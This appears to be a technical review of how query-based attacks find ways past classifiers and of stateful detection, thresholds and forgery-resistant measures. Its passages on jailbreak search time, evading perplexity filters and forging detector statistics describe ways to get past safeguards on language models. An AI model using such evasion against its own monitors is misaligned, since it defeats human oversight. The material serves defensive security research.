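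Most of the measurements come from attacks on image classifiers, where the service returns either a confidence for every label or only the top label, which corresponds to a verdict. NES, a 2018 attack, tries random changes and averages the results to estimate which changes help. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) reports that NES needs about 900 queries per altered image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, when the service returns confidences. The label-only version has to estimate each confidence from the labels of many nearby images. It needed 325,200 queries on average on the same set of photographs in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). The Boundary Attack, which was designed to use only labels, needed 14,720.

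Later attacks closed much of this gap. The table gives average query counts from Feng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. Each figure includes about 50 queries that the attacker used to identify the service's type of defence.

| Attack | What the service returns | Attacker's aim | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Confidences | A chosen wrong label | 861 |
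| QEBA | Label only | A chosen wrong label | 948 |
| HSJA | Label only | A chosen wrong label | 1,063 |
| Square | Confidences | Any wrong label | 67 |
| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong label | 146 |
| Boundary | Label only | Any wrong label | 680 |

When the attack aimed for a chosen label, hiding the confidences raised the number of queries by only 10% to 25%. The comparison is rough, because the attacks that use confidences limited the change to any one pixel, while the others limited the overall change. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that a service can easily defend against attacks that need confidences by truncating the confidences or adding noise to them. Attackers can then fall back on label-only methods. Hiding the confidences is still worth doing, since only convenience is lost, but it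 no longer makes the search impractical on images.

### Detecting the search itself

Whatever feedback they use, these attacks send hundreds or thousands of close variations on one input, which ordinary users seldom do. Stateful detection looks for this pattern by comparing each input with earlier ones, as well as judging it on its own.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner built one of the first such detectors. A neural network, which they call a similarity encoder, turns each query image into a list of 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to altered versions of the same picture. For each account, the service saves the lists from recent queries, but not the images, either for a set time or up to a set number of queries. When a new query arrives, the detector compares its list with the saved ones and averages the distances to the 50 closest. If the average is below a threshold, the service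 treats the query as part of an attack, clears the saved history and closes the account.

They set the threshold so that random photographs from the training set, sent one after another, would trigger it 0.1% of the time. One detection closes an account, so if false alarms were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated photographs would have a 63% chance of losing the account. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

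The number of detections measures the attacker's effort, because each one forces the attacker to open another account. The unmodified NES attack triggered 6,377 detections per altered image and the Boundary Attack 288. Both triggered one detection for every 51 queries, so the detector fired almost as soon as it had 50 earlier queries to compare.

An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise the queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tried this with transformations that change an image substantially but usually not its label. The most effective, a neural network trained for the purpose, worked on 76% of images and triggered 97 detections for each success, or one per 138 queries. If the detector had compared plain pixel distances instead of using its similarity encoder, it would have caught the same attack only 12 times. An attack that used a locally trained copy of the classifier triggered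 fewer detections, 82, but worked only 14% of the time, even though it had the easier aim of producing any wrong label.

They also estimated the time and money an attacker would need to use a single account and never trigger the detector, assuming the attacker somehow knew which queries were risky. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, waiting out 97 near-detections takes 9,700 hours, more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to flush them out each time with harmless ones, about 970,000 in total. At the $1.50 per thousand that Google charged at the time, one altered image would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 on an undefended service. Storing the 10,000 queries would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

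Stateful detection cannot catch an attacker who prepares an image on another model and sends it once. To stop this, Chen, Carlini and Wagner retrained the classifier on altered images made with other models. The success rate of one such attack fell from 74% to 14%, but errors on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. The detector also doesn't help against an attacker who will accept any misclassified photograph. The original classifier was wrong about 8% of the time, so such an attacker would expect to find an error within about 13 unrelated tries.

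### What a closed account reveals

The attacker does not have the similarity encoder and cannot see its outputs directly. But if the service closes an account straight after a query, the attacker learns that this query was too close to the earlier ones.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate that each closed account can leak about 5.6 bits of information about the encoder. They assume that an attacker sends 50 queries to fill the history, then sends queries that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of being detected. The account closes after about 68 queries on average, and the attacker gets the information from exactly when it closes. Building a copy of the encoder usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, so they expect an attacker to need thousands of accounts.

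Delaying the closure makes its timing less informative. Suppose the service waits until the number of queries on the account reaches the next power of two, and no account sends more than 2²⁰, or about a million. The closure can then happen at only 21 points, so it can reveal at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. But a detected attacker can keep sending queries until the closure, which could halve the number of accounts a direct attack requires. A finer schedule, where each possible closing point is 10% later than the one before, allows at most 10% more queries. The most effective disguised attack would then need 88 accounts instead of 97.

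The finer schedule can leak at most 6.7 bits per closure, however patient the attacker. The 5.6 bits for immediate closure are what an attacker gets by learning as much as possible per query, and a more patient attacker can get more. By lowering the chance of detection to 1 in 1,000 per query, an attacker could learn about 11 bits from one account under immediate closure, using about 1,050 queries.

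The same precaution applies to a threshold that depends on an account's record. If the threshold drops immediately after a suspicious query, the attacker can find out which query caused it. If the provider updates the threshold once a day, the attacker learns only that something in the day's traffic looked suspicious, but can keep querying against the old threshold until the update.

### Many accounts and a shared history

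A detector that keeps a separate history for each account is stronger when accounts cost more. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the detector that Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed worked as intended and banned an account about every 50 queries, but the attacks needed fewer queries than the ones it was originally tested against. The six attacks in the table used between 2 and 21 accounts per altered image. That costs $20 to $210 at $10 an account, or $4,000 to $42,000 at $2,000, the price assumed earlier for an approved account.

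Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assume that attackers control many accounts, so their system, Blacklight, keeps one history for all users. It rounds off the pixel values of each image, cuts the image into short overlapping stretches and converts each stretch into a hash, a code that cannot be turned back into pixels. A sample of these hashes serves as the image's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares enough hashes with an earlier one from any account, the service rejects the query instead of closing the account. In their tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within the first two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed.

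A provider cannot keep every fingerprint forever, so Blacklight clears its history every day or two. According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years, or roughly 1,100 resets, to complete the fastest attack. The estimate holds only if the attacker keeps sending queries that Blacklight recognises as similar.

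Feng and colleagues showed that attackers do not have to do that. A rejection means that the defence counted two queries as too similar, so an attacker can use rejections to learn how far apart the next queries need to be. They adapted six existing attacks in this way and tried them on four stateful defences, including Blacklight, a similar system called PIHA, and a detector that protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. The standard attacks had never succeeded against Blacklight, but the adapted versions succeeded 81% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. On larger photographs, the success rates of some adapted attacks fell as low as 38%, but at least one attack reached 99% or more for every combination of defence and dataset.

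The extra cost was small. NES took about 1,500 queries against Blacklight and 900 without it, a difference of less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest increase was about $18, for a label-only attack on larger photographs. These averages leave out failed attempts, so they understate the cost of the less reliable attacks. Even so, an attacker who adapts faces nothing close to the three-year estimate, which assumed an attacker who did not.

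### The trade-off with false positives

A defense can also reject queries that are less similar to each other. When Feng and colleagues relaxed Blacklight's similarity limit from 0.5 to 0.7, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that such a trade-off exists. Their simpler theorem covers a defence that rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the whole rounded list matches an earlier one. It assumes that each ordinary image lies near its own list of whole numbers and counts as a false positive if it rounds to a different one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to every value. If α is the false positive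 rate, then

detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ · (1 − α)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a single value, β = 0.5 and α = 1%, the detection rate cannot exceed 69%. Allowing a false positive rate of 10% raises the limit only to 71%.

The published limit is correct but much looser than it could be. Its formula uses the probability that the noise changes all d rounded values, even though changing one is enough to avoid a match. With ten values and α = 1%, the limit is above 99.99%, which rules out almost nothing. Using the probability that at least one value changes lowers the limit to about 3%.

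The second theorem replaces rounding with any method of comparing images that stretches distances by a factor between K_L and K_U. If M is the average distance between two ordinary images, the detection rate is at most the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than

(K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α)

This limit also rises with the false positive rate. But K_U / K_L is never less than 1, so the limit is close to 100% unless the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated images. Attackers who want an alteration to go unnoticed use much less noise than that, so the theorem proves the direction of the trade-off but gives little information about its size.

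Hooda and colleagues also measured the tradeoff between detection and false positives, using up to a million images from each of two collections. For both Blacklight and PIHA, detecting more attack queries always meant more false positives, and the tradeoff got worse as the attacker spread the queries more widely.

With a moving threshold, a provider could apply the relaxed limit of 0.7 only to accounts with poor records and keep 0.5 for everyone else, which would spare most users the extra false positives. But attackers with clean accounts would then face the same defence that Feng and colleagues overcame.

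### Defences since 2023

More recent designs judge the whole sequence of queries instead of comparing each new query with the closest earlier one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, link each query to the earlier ones it most resembles. Attack queries tend to form a branching tree, because the attacker tries many variations of one image, then repeats the process with a better one, whereas ordinary queries are mostly scattered. In their tests, adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, and the false positive rate was 0.04%. They assume that changing accounts costs the attacker almost nothing, so the result does not depend on accounts being expensive. However, both adaptation methods they tested predate the defence, and an attacker who knew about the tree could try to change its shape.

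The defence by Lee and colleagues has two stages. The first picks out similar queries, using random samples of each image and a secret random offset so that the attacker can't easily learn what counts as similar. The second uses a standard statistical test for correlation in the classifier's confidence over time to decide whether to flag a series of queries. The confidence varies without a pattern across near-identical frames from a security camera, but it is correlated across the queries in an attack because each query depends on the results of earlier ones.

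The second stage greatly reduced false alarms. On sequences of 50 queries, the system flagged all 100 attacks and none of 300 harmless sequences, which included camera frames and noisy copies of a single picture. Blacklight at its default settings also caught every attack but flagged about two-thirds of the harmless sequences. Lee and colleagues also hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 7,000 others. On larger photographs, about 6% of the queries their system flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight. (They call this figure the false positive rate, a term that usually means the share of harmless queries that are flagged.) The system checks queries from all accounts together, so splitting the attack across accounts would not be enough to hide it.

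They then tried two of the adapted attacks from 2023 on the first stage alone, using 20 images from each of two datasets. Neither attack succeeded on any image within 50,000 queries. Without a defence, the same attacks needed between 20,000 and 35,000 queries.

The result on larger photographs is encouraging, since the same two attacks succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time. The CIFAR-10 result is much less informative, because there the attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for them. The attacks were probably not working properly in the CIFAR-10 test, or the two teams ran them under different conditions. Twenty failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The attackers also had not designed an attack against this particular defence.

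Nearly all of this evidence concerns images. Comparing prompts is harder in one respect, because many harmless users of a language model routinely send near-copies. A company's customer-service application, for example, may attach the same long instructions to every question. A detector would have to ignore the shared text and compare only the part that changes, and an attacker could try to hide variations in the ignored text.

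### Search cost in expert hours

For language models, testers more often report working time than query counts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI companies' safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and has found them in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first took an expert 10 minutes, and breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

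This is a large increase in search time, but it can't be attributed to moving thresholds. AISI does not name the systems or say how they set their thresholds. It credits the progress to companies combining safety training, additional monitoring of conversations, and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks. The two times also measure different work. The expert spent the 10 minutes finding a public jailbreak and applying it to the first system, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. Blocking every published jailbreak could by itself account for most of the 40-fold increase.

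In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher on the testing team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He credits the improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. His figures vary widely at a single point in time. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. One model took about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

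Constitutional Classifiers++ contains a moving threshold, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, but Anthropic changed the classifiers at the same time, so the 30 hours don't measure the threshold's effect alone. Expert time also may not remain the main resource an attack requires, since in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

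## Whether a continuous measure is hard to forge

When we measure an attack's difficulty by counting queries, we assume that the attacker has to find a boundary by trial and error. An attacker who can forge the risk measure, by giving a harmful input the same statistics as harmless ones, avoids much of that search because the detector then applies its most lenient threshold. Proponents of moving thresholds expect forgery to be hard because a measure such as perplexity can take any value on a continuous scale.

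### The argument in four steps

Published work contains pieces of this argument. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach* claims that a restrictive detector forces attackers into a small and exact range of values. *Polymorphic blending attacks*, a 2006 paper on network intrusion, recounts that detectors of unusual traffic had worked well because attackers could make their attacks look different from one another but could not make them look normal. (It then describes an attack that does look normal.) Neither spells out the whole argument. A fair reconstruction has four steps:

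1. The risk measure can take a continuum of values.
2. A harmful input gets through only if its value lands in the right range.
3. An input rarely lands there by chance.
4. Forging the measure is therefore costly.

How hard a measure is to forge depends on how much of its scale the detector accepts, not on whether the measure is continuous. Under the rule τ = 0.9 − 0.4r, for example, a harmful input with s = 0.62 passes at any r up to 0.7, which is most of the scale.

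Most detectors accept everything on one side of a threshold. A perplexity filter flags text that is too improbable and passes anything more predictable. CPD Online keeps a running sum that rises when entropy is high and falls when it is low, so low entropy can't trigger an alarm. An attacker therefore doesn't need to hit an exact value and can safely make the text more predictable than necessary.

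### Five statistics with narrow ranges

Some detectors accept only a narrow range. A detector of tampered sensor data, for instance, can flag a signal that varies too little as well as one that varies too much. Suppose a detector measures five statistics and accepts each one only in a range covering 2% of its scale, and that random inputs spread evenly and independently over all five scales. A random input then passes with probability 0.02⁵, or one in 312.5 million. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the price in the earlier image example, that many tries would cost about $470,000. An attacker running a private copy of the detector at 1,000 inputs a second would need about three and a half days.

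These figures assume that each try returns a single verdict on all five statistics together. An attacker who gets more detailed responses needs far fewer tries, provided they can adjust each statistic without changing the others.

| What each response reveals | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| One verdict on all five together | about 312.5 million on average |
| Pass or fail for each statistic | at most 250 |
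| Whether each statistic is too high or too low | about 30 |

If the detector reports a pass or fail for each statistic, the attacker can search the five scales one at a time, trying up to 50 positions on each, instead of searching 312.5 million combinations. If the response also shows whether a value is too high or too low, six halvings narrow each scale to less than 2% of its range, so all five scales take 30 queries.

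In practice, an attacker can seldom change one statistic without changing others. Adding a sentence to a prompt changes its length, perplexity and entropy together, so correcting one can make another wrong, and the attacker may need many more than 30 queries. But statistics that move together are also easier to satisfy by chance. Perplexity and average entropy, for example, both reflect how predictable a text is. If an input that satisfies one of the five statistics has a 50% chance of satisfying each of the other four, about 800 random tries are enough.

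Chance is also the wrong benchmark, because attackers don't have to start from random inputs. Each accepted range must contain nearly all harmless traffic, since even five independent ranges that each hold 99% of harmless inputs would together flag 4.9% of them. An attacker can therefore start from an ordinary text that falls within all five ranges and look for a harmful version that still does.

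### Match scores as a guide

Most statistics change gradually as the input changes. Replacing a single strange word with a common one usually lowers perplexity slightly, whereas a password with one wrong character gets the same refusal as one with ten. As with a returned score, an attacker who can see the value knows that the change helped. An attacker can work out some measures even faster. If r is a weighted sum of 128 known features and the service returns its exact value, each response gives a linear equation in the weights, so the attacker can solve for all of them with 128 well-chosen inputs.

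Researchers tested this kind of guidance on face and fingerprint recognition more than twenty years ago. A biometric system converts a new image of a person into a template, a compact digital description, and computes a match score by comparing it with a stored template. The system accepts people with high scores, so an attacker tries to raise the score. Many vendors claimed that nobody could recreate a face from its template.

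*Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) describes how an attacker can forge a match using only match scores. The method, hill climbing, makes small changes to an image and keeps those that raise the score. Adler's program could request scores and had a collection of other people's faces, but it had no picture of the target. For a representative target, the estimated probability that the match was genuine, given its score, rose from 0.229 to 0.998. In *Attacks on biometric systems* (2004), Uludag and Jain used hill climbing to build artificial fingerprint templates and tested the attack on a large database.

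A face has far more than five adjustable features, and a random image would almost never match a particular person closely. The attack still succeeds because the score rises even when a change brings the image only slightly closer to a match.

### Rounding the score

One defence is to round the score, so that most small changes leave it the same. The BioAPI Consortium, an industry group that wrote a common software interface for biometric systems, recommended this in 2001. Adler's 2004 paper tests the defence against a modified attack, which first makes one part of the image worse until the score is just below a rounding step. A small improvement elsewhere can then push the score over the step, so the attacker can again use the rounded score to tell which changes help.

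Adler tried three levels of rounding on five faces. Each run made 135,000 comparisons and took about two hours on a desktop computer of the time. With almost no rounding, the attack reached a confidence of 0.998. A medium step reduced this to 0.997 and the coarsest to 0.978. The coarsest step raised the estimated chance of a false match from 0.2% to 2.2%, so the reconstructed face would not have passed a system that accepts 1% of impostors.

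Coarse rounding helps the defender, but it also removes information that legitimate software needs, and Adler expected better versions of the attack. A system with a 1% false accept rate also accepts about one stranger in a hundred, so an attacker with a few hundred photographs would probably find a match without optimising anything.

The coarsest rounding of a score leaves only a yes or no. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) reports that an attacker who can submit enough inputs can still reconstruct the template from these answers, accurately enough to recover images of the face. The targeted systems protect the stored template with methods such as fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare encrypted data without decrypting it, but each authentication result still depends on the template. Withholding the score slows the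 attack without preventing it, as with the boundary searches on image classifiers.

A designer could round r in the same way, but that would turn a smooth threshold into a stepped one, which is easier to exploit.

### Imitating normal behaviour

Attackers can also work out what behavior is normal and design the attack to resemble it. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied detectors that monitor a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file. The standard design records every sequence of six consecutive calls made during normal operation, then counts the sequences in new activity that are not in that record.

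An attack would almost never look normal by chance. If there are 200 system calls and the record holds 2,000 runs of six calls, a random run of six has a one in 32 billion chance of appearing in the record, and a whole attack contains many runs.

A deliberate attacker has much better odds. Wagner and Soto point out that nearly every system call can serve as harmless padding, so the attacker can surround the damaging calls with whatever makes the sequence look familiar. Most of these detectors also ignored the details of each call, so they couldn't distinguish opening a harmless file from opening the password file. Wagner and Soto modified an existing attack program so that it evaded a detector called pH. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector's design and can approximate the record by examining similar machines. The attacker can then do all the trial and error on their own computer.

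Continuous statistics gave no better protection than discrete system calls. The detectors in *Polymorphic blending attacks* compare how often each byte value occurs in network traffic with its usual frequency. There are 256 byte values, so a random packet has almost no chance of matching the whole profile. But each frequency depends mainly on how many times that byte appears, so an attacker can adjust the frequencies almost separately. Fogla and Lee report in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* that these attacks evaded some network detectors by matching the statistics of the attack packets to those of normal traffic.

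Some detectors accept such a wide range of sensor readings that an attacker barely has to imitate real ones. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four detectors that monitor sensor readings for tampering in industrial plants. Three failed against fake signals made without any model of the plant. In some cases a constant value reduced the detection rate to zero, although a person would notice a reading that never changed.

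The fourth detector resisted all of the attacks, which Erba and Tippenhauer attribute to the properties it checks. They distinguish agreement between sensors, plausible change over time, and normal statistics such as the average and spread. Checking agreement between sensors is especially useful when the attacker controls only some of them. They compare this to an attacker who replays old footage from a security camera. The recording may be flawless, but the weather in it will not match what another camera sees. The defence then depends much more on the attacker being unable to control the second camera than on the precision of the measurements.

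In voice recognition, generative models have made imitation easier. Modern systems reduce a recording to a list of numbers and compare it with the speaker's stored list. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to fool them. Small calculated changes to a recording work when the attacker has full access to the recognition model, but they often fail when the sound is played through a loudspeaker in a room. Synthetic voices succeed without access to the model, and attackers can now make one from seconds of speech instead of hours.

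The calculated changes fail because background noise and echoes disturb values that the attacker had set precisely, which somewhat supports the idea that exact ranges are hard to hit. A voice clone avoids this problem by reproducing the whole voice, so the individual measurements come out roughly right together. Fluent jailbreaks evade perplexity filters similarly, because fluent text has normal perplexity.

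### Measures that depend on a secret

In the cases so far, the attacker knew the measure or could learn about it from responses. A designer can deny the attacker that knowledge by keeping part of the measure secret.

Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, randomize the features used by detectors that look for traces of editing in photographs. The designer starts with a large set of features, such as statistics of neighbouring pixels, and trains the detector on a random subset. The attacker knows the full set, the training data and the type of detector, but not the subset, and so has to aim at all the features at once.

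Suppose there are 1,000 features, each averaging +1 in edited images and −1 in originals, and that they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags an image if the average of its chosen features is above zero. With 25 features, it makes an error on about three images in ten million. An attacker who lowers every feature by just over 1 evades a detector that uses all 1,000. If the detector instead uses 25 features that the attacker can't identify, the same image passes only about half the time, because the average of those 25 may be above or below zero. To have a 95% chance of evading this detector, the attacker has to lower every feature by about 1.33.

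In this example, secrecy makes the attacker change the image by a third more. Using nine features instead of 25 raises the extra change to about 55%, but also raises the detector's error rate to 0.13%. Chen and colleagues derive the same kind of trade-off between security and accuracy. In experiments on two types of editing, they found that attacks had to be considerably stronger, while accuracy on ordinary images barely fell.

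Their results assume that the attacker can't query the detector. The choice of 25 features out of 1,000 is a secret of about 165 bits, longer than many encryption keys. But each verdict from the detector can reveal up to one bit of it, and partial knowledge of the features helps an attacker in a way that partial knowledge of a key usually doesn't.

Hiding only the constants of a moving threshold helps the designer less. Suppose the provider replaces the 0.4 in the example rule with a secret weight between 0.2 and 0.6, and picks a new one every day. To be sure of getting input B (s = 0.7, r = 0.8) past the detector, the attacker has to lower r to 0.33 instead of 0.5. If the attacker can lower r to zero, the input passes whatever the weight is.

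Keeping information secret from an attacker is most valuable where knowing it would let them produce a perfect forgery. Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who interferes with a physical plant and also controls its sensor readings. If the attacker knows exactly how the plant responds, they can calculate the effect of their interference and subtract it from every reading. The readings then have the same probability distribution as in normal operation, so no detector that relies on them can detect the attack, however many continuous statistics it computes.

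To prevent this, Griffioen and colleagues propose changing the plant's behaviour at random over time. Suppose a disturbance to a tank normally shrinks to 90% of its size at each step. An attacker who adds 10 units expects the effect to be 10, 9 and 8.1, and subtracts those amounts from the readings. If the operator has secretly changed the rate to 80%, the true effect is 10, 8 and 6.4, so the altered readings are wrong by 0, 1 and 1.7. The operator can detect the attack if these errors are large compared with the ordinary noise.

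The operator has to know the sequence of changes, so a random number generator produces it from a secret starting value. Griffioen and colleagues compare this value to a cryptographic key. They also warn that the longer the plant's behaviour stays the same, the more easily an attacker can learn it. Altering the plant can make it harder to run well, so one version leaves the plant alone and attaches an extra system whose behaviour changes. They tested the designs only in simulation.

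The threshold in the rule τ = 0.9 − 0.4r also moves, but the rule contains no secret of this kind.

### When matching the statistics weakens the attack

Forgery can also be hard when the defender has no secret, if an attack has to look abnormal to do damage. *Data-Injection Attacks* (Esnaola, Perlaza and Sun, 2021) analyzes this case for power grids. A grid operator estimates the state of the grid from many sensors, and an attacker adds errors to the readings to distort the estimate. Small errors are hard to detect but distort the estimate only slightly.

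They derive the least detectable attack that causes a required amount of distortion. It puts all of its effort into the pattern of false readings that gives the most distortion for a given amount of statistical abnormality. Let D be the size of the distortion, and let λ describe how efficient that best pattern is. In their model, if the operator sets the false positive rate to 1%, the share of attacks that go unnoticed is

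Φ(2.33 − D/√λ)

with Φ defined as before. If √λ is 1, a distortion of 1 goes unnoticed 91% of the time, a distortion of 2 goes unnoticed 63% of the time and a distortion of 4 only 5% of the time. The attacker can choose a point on this curve but cannot get off it. The model does favour the operator, who is assumed to know which pattern of false readings to look for.

The attacker in the tank example faces no such curve. Both attackers falsify readings, but on the grid the false readings cause the harm, because the operator acts on a distorted estimate. In the plant, the harm happens in the tank, and the false readings only hide it. Matching normal statistics limits the damage an attacker can do when that damage has to come through the quantity the detector measures.

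By this test, most of the statistics that detectors compute from text are poor choices. A harmful request can have any perplexity or length, so an attacker can bring both into the normal range without necessarily making the answer less dangerous. The internal activations of a language model are more promising. In the attacks on MTK, for example, the more the attackers focused on evasion, the less often they jailbroke the model.

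### A forgery test from 2026

The clearest measurements of forgery come from *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026), a detector with a fixed threshold. It addresses the case where a company gets an image generator certified and later switches to a cheaper one. FARE checks whether a single image came from the certified generator. It cuts the image into small patches, scores each for the faint traces that generators leave, and averages the ten most suspicious scores.

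Yao and Juarez narrowed the accepted range by training their detector, FARE, to reject slightly altered versions of certified images. At a 1% false positive rate, FARE detected 96.4% of images from generators closely related to the certified one, compared with 1.7% when trained without the altered images. The score was just as continuous in both versions, so the improvement came from training on the altered images.

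They then tried to forge the traces with full knowledge of the detector. The attack could change each pixel by at most 2.5% of its full range, and it counted as a success only if the result still looked like the original, as measured by LPIPS, a score for how different two images appear, where zero means identical. The table gives the share of initially detected images that the detector accepted after the attack.

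| Highest LPIPS allowed | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 0.025 | 0.40% |
| 0.05 | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 5.53% |
| 0.25 | 23.86% |
| 0.5 | 58.10% |
| No limit | 77.64% |

Yao and Juarez use the limit of 0.05 for their main result. At that limit, an attacker who sees only accept or reject succeeded on 0.14% of images after 5,000 queries each, or about 3.6 million queries per success.

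The difficulty of forgery depends on how closely the forged image must match the original. A customer never sees the original, so a dishonest provider needs the final image to look good but not to stay close to the original. Some images with an LPIPS of 0.25 may be good enough to sell, and at that limit nearly a quarter of the forgeries succeed. The 0.67% success rate is for forging the traces while preserving a particular image, which is harder than what the provider has to do.

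A provider could also generate several images with the substitute, check them and deliver one that passes. FARE misses 3.6% of images from the related generators without any attack, so if images pass independently, the provider would need about 28 tries on average to get one that passes. This would save money only if the substitute cost less than a 28th as much to run as the certified generator. The detector can therefore deter the provider by making cheating more expensive than honesty, even if forgery remains possible. But 28 tries would hardly deter an attacker looking for one working jailbreak, who may gain far more from a success.

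Yao and Juarez explicitly do not claim that FARE is cryptographically unforgeable. They also did not test attacks that alter the generating process, such as training the cheaper generator to leave the same traces as the certified one. Like voice cloning, such an attack could produce convincing forgeries without a separate hill-climbing search for each image.

### What a digital signature does differently

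Cryptographers have a much stricter standard for forgery. To sign a message, a sender combines it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the secret key, even though the method is public and the attacker may see many valid signatures on other messages.

A signature with one wrong bit fails in the same way as a random string, so a failed attempt gives the attacker no information about how to improve it. Designers commonly aim for 128 bits of security, meaning the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The five statistics in the earlier example give about 28 bits of protection against random guessing, and by the same calculation twenty-three would give more than 128. But if the attacker could learn whether each statistic was too high or too low, and adjust it separately, 138 queries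 would be enough.

*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2015) connects robust detection to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set and sometimes wrongly reports a match. An attacker who sees its answers can look for items that cause these errors. Naor and Yogev proved that, against attackers with limited computing power, a compact filter can resist this only if one-way functions exist. If they do, a designer can build a resistant filter with a secret key.

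*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) presents classification tasks in which small harmful changes to an input exist, but no efficient attacker can find them without breaking a cryptographic assumption. The construction puts digital signatures in the inputs. It shows that computational difficulty can protect a classifier, but ordinary prompts and photographs do not contain such signatures.

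A valid signature on a prompt would show who sent it and that nobody had altered it on the way, but not that the request was harmless, because users write their own prompts. A provider could use signatures to make the identity behind r hard to forge, as long as attackers can't steal the key or sign up under a false name, but signatures would not make perplexity, entropy or length any harder to forge.

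## Fixed and moving thresholds compared directly

Most tests of a detector use a single threshold rule, so they can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the score. A few studies vary the rule, but their thresholds move with time, with recent traffic or at random, not with a measured property of the input. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about a rule like τ = 0.9 − 0.4r.

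### A threshold for each hour of the day

In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri and colleagues analyse a game between the operator of a physical system and an attacker who tampers with its sensor readings. Their example is a water network over one day, where an undetected attack does damage each hour in proportion to that hour's demand for water. A lower threshold detects attacks sooner but raises more false alarms. The most sensitive setting catches an attack in the hour it starts, with a false positive rate of 95%, while the least sensitive takes 23 hours, with a rate of 2%.

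The operator moves first and sets a threshold for every hour. The attacker knows all of these thresholds, picks the hour in which to start and continues until the detector raises an alarm. The operator's loss is

L = C_F · Σ FP(τₖ) + C_T · N + Σ D(k)

C_F is the cost of a false alarm, FP(τₖ) is the false positive rate at the threshold for hour k, C_T is the cost of changing the threshold, and N is the number of changes. The last sum adds up the damage D(k) from the start of the attack until it is detected. The table compares the best fixed threshold with the best schedule when a false alarm costs 8 and a change costs 10.

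| | Fixed threshold | Schedule of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 6 hours all day | 23 hours in hours 1–11, 1 hour in hours 12–15, 3 hours in hours 17–23 |
| Attacker's best starting time | Hour 9 | Hour 13 |
| Damage before detection | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 82.86 | 99.88 |
| Total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

The schedule lowers the total loss by 24%, even though the attacker knows the whole schedule. The operator gains by accepting slow detection when an attack can do little damage, and can then tolerate many more false alarms at busy times. An attack that starts in hour 1 continues until the threshold drops in hour 12, but demand is so low in those hours that it does no more damage than a two-hour attack starting in hour 13. If each threshold change adds 45 or more to the loss, the best schedule is a fixed threshold.

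Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gain to damage that varies over time. In their model, a moving threshold also helps because an hour at a sensitive setting can catch attacks that began earlier. With the fixed threshold, the false positive rate is about 43% in every hour, and an attack does damage in seven hours, counting the one in which it starts. The operator could instead use the most sensitive setting for one hour in seven and the least sensitive for the other six. No attack would last longer than before, and the average false positive rate would fall to about 15%. If changing the threshold carried no penalty, this schedule would outperform the fixed threshold even with constant demand. It would not help a detector that checks each prompt only once, on arrival, because lowering the threshold later cannot catch a prompt that has already passed.

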